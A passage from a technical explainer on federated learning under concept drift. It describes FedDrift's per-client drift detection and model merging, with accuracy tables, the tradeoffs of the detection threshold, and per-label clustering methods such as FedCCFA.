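| FEROMA | 86.5% | 88.9% |

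FEROMA scored highest when the inputs changed, but it scored below APFL, which gives each client a private model, when the labelling rules changed. Its score of 88.9% is for the case where each client is already matched to the right model. With 20 labels per class, it scored 80.1%.

The test conditions favoured APFL in the right-hand column. The inputs changed again before testing, but the labelling rules did not, so each private model was tested on the rule it was last trained on. A client whose rule changed after training would need new labels before either method could help it.

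FEROMA keeps only the final round's models. If a labelling rule appears only partway through training and returns after deployment, the model for it is lost unless the server has stored it.

### Rules that change at different times

Clients usually change their labelling rules at different times, for instance when clinics adopt a new guideline one after another. If they all changed at once, the server could discard the old data and retrain one model. Suppose the old and new guidelines disagree on a fraction $q$ of scans, and a share $s$ of the data already follows the new one. By the rule given earlier, the lowest error a single model can reach is $q\,\min(s,\,1-s)$. With $q=0.4$, this error rises from zero to 20% when half the clinics have switched, then returns to zero when the last one has. A model trained on all past data does worse still, because old labels remain in the majority after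 clinics switch. If each clinic collects scans at a constant rate and switches after a year, its old labels outnumber its new ones for another year.

*Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* shows that monitoring the average error at the server is not enough when clients change their labelling rule at different times. The average mixes clients that have changed with clients that have not, so a global test gives an unclear signal. Even if the server notices the change and starts a new model, clients using the old rule and clients using the new one both train it.

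The paper's method, FedDrift, detects changes at each client instead. It works in time steps, each of which brings every client new labelled data and contains several rounds of training. At time $t$, a client calculates the average loss $\ell_k^{(t)}$ of every current model $k$ on its new data, and reports a new rule if

$$\min_k \ell_k^{(t)}>\min_k \ell_k^{(t-1)}+\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is a threshold. The minimum over models lets the client distinguish a rule that is new to the whole federation from one that is new only to itself. If it switches to a guideline that another group already follows, that group's model fits its new data, so the client joins the group and no new model is necessary.

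A simple version, FedDrift-Eager, puts all the clients that report a new rule in the same step into one new cluster. This mixes conflicting labels if two new rules appear at once. FedDrift gives each of these clients a model of its own and then merges models that turn out to be compatible. If $L_{ij}$ is the loss of model $i$ on the data of cluster $j$, the distance between two clusters is

$$D_{ij}=\max(L_{ij}-L_{ii},\;L_{ji}-L_{jj},\;0).$$

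The server keeps merging the closest pair of models until every remaining distance is at least $\kappa$. In both tests, $\kappa$ is thus the largest rise in loss that still counts as the same rule. The server repeats the merging at every step, because two new models for the same rule can look incompatible until they have trained longer.

In one run with ten MNIST clients and four labelling rules, six clients changed their rule at the third step. Five reported the change and each received its own model, while the sixth kept its old model. One step later, the server merged the three models that belonged to one of the new rules. After the fifth step, each rule had one model.

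The table gives average accuracy over ten time steps, excluding the steps at which rules changed, when no client could have adapted yet. The "latest data only" methods discard all data older than one step, and the oracle is given every client's rule at all times.

| Method | SINE, two rules | MNIST, two rules | MNIST, four rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg on all past data | 52.1% | 87.4% | 83.0% |
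| FedAvg, latest data only | 86.3% | 92.3% | 81.4% |
| IFCA, latest data only | 98.5% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| CFL, latest data only | 96.9% | 90.7% | 80.5% |
| FedDrift-Eager | 97.5% | 95.5% | 90.7% |
| FedDrift | 97.4% | 95.5% | 93.8% |
| Oracle | 98.5% | 95.5% | 94.3% |

With two labelling rules, FedDrift-Eager, the simpler version of FedDrift, was as accurate as the full one. With four, it treated two rules that appeared at the same time as one and lost three points of accuracy. CFL split clients quickly after a change but never reunited those that had adopted the same rule at different times. On SEA, another synthetic dataset, FedDrift had no advantage with two rules (87.3%, against 87.9% for FedAvg on the latest data) and a small advantage with four.

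The paper's real-world test uses satellite images of buildings and land, with five world regions as clients and years as time steps. FedDrift reached 64.8% accuracy, and the best method without multiple models reached 58.9%. These data change mainly in label frequency, such as a rise in single-unit homes in Africa in 2014, so the result is not evidence about changing labelling rules. It does show that the detection test responds to a rise in loss from any cause.

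FedDrift needs a lot of communication and computation because every client must receive and evaluate every model. Fenoglio and colleagues found that it took over 300 times as long as FLUX, and they could not run it with 100 clients. FedDrift also sends a model trained on one client's data to all the others, which may reveal information about that data. Allowing only one new shared model per time step lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on MNIST with four labelling rules.

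### False alarms and missed changes

If the threshold $\kappa$ is too low, clients that still follow the same rule train separate models on less data. If it is too high, clients with different rules keep training the same model, and the error floor returns.

In the earlier example of clients estimating a mean, each client receives 20 new scores per time step, and its group's estimate has an error of 0.001. Suppose a client's true mean may jump by 0.89, the distance between the groups at $\delta^2=0.2$, to a value that no group has.

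- After a false alarm, the client uses only its own 20 scores, and its error rises to 0.05.
- After a missed change, it keeps its old group's estimate, and its error rises to 0.8.

A missed change adds 16 times as much error as a false alarm, but far more clients can raise a false alarm. If one client in a hundred changes at each step, a test with a 20% false-alarm rate adds about 0.010 to the average error in that step, while ignoring all changes adds 0.008. Over time, ignoring changes becomes worse than testing, because merging can undo a false alarm at the next step, while a missed change can keep causing errors.

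If FedDrift's test misses a change, it can also fail to detect it later, because it compares each step's loss with the previous step's, which is already high. The client recovers if another client with the same new rule reports the change, since a suitable model then exists. A gradual change in the rule may raise the loss by less than $\kappa$ at every step and never trigger the test.

Small samples make both errors common. With 20 scores per step and a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, the test misses nearly half of the jumps in this example. With 80 scores, it misses about 8%. If a server raises the threshold to avoid false alarms for clients with little data, it will miss many of their real changes.

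### Regrouping only what has changed

Regrouping whole clients wastes data when a rule changes for only a few labels. A clinic that starts swapping two codes still agrees with its old group about all the others. FedCCFA, by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), therefore clusters the output layer separately for each label. The server compares the clients' rows of output weights for that label and averages only the similar ones, while all clients share the feature-extraction layers.

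Groups that swap different pairs of digits can then share their rows for the other six digits, which hard clustering prevents. If a client stops swapping 1 and 7, only those two rows need new partners. The comparison is less reliable for labels that are rare on a client, because the client has few examples to fit those rows with.

Fielding (2026) also limits regrouping, by detecting drift at each client and re-clustering selectively instead of regrouping the whole federation after every change. Full regrouping can give better clusters, but it also moves clients whose data have not changed, and a cluster's model must then adapt to its new members. When FLUX clusters again, it can take a similar precaution by starting each new cluster from the model of the old cluster with the nearest summary. On MNIST with two changes during training and one before testing, this version reached 89.5% accuracy,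 compared with 75.5% for CFL, the best of the older methods.

A client must also decide whether to keep its old data. If its labelling rule has changed, its old examples of disputed inputs have wrong labels, and it should discard them. If only its inputs or label frequencies have changed, the old labels are still right, and discarding the examples makes the model forget information that may be useful again. FedDAA (2025) separates these cases, treating a change in $P(y\mid x)$ as real drift and keeping historical data after the other kinds of change.

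A client cannot tell from a rise in loss whether its labelling rule or its inputs have changed, since unfamiliar images can raise loss as much as new labels can. It has to compare how it labelled similar inputs before and after the change. If a clinic installs a new scanner and adopts a new guideline on the same day, it may have no similar scans to compare. Keeping the old data then does little harm to a sufficiently flexible model, because the old and new labels apply to scans that look different.
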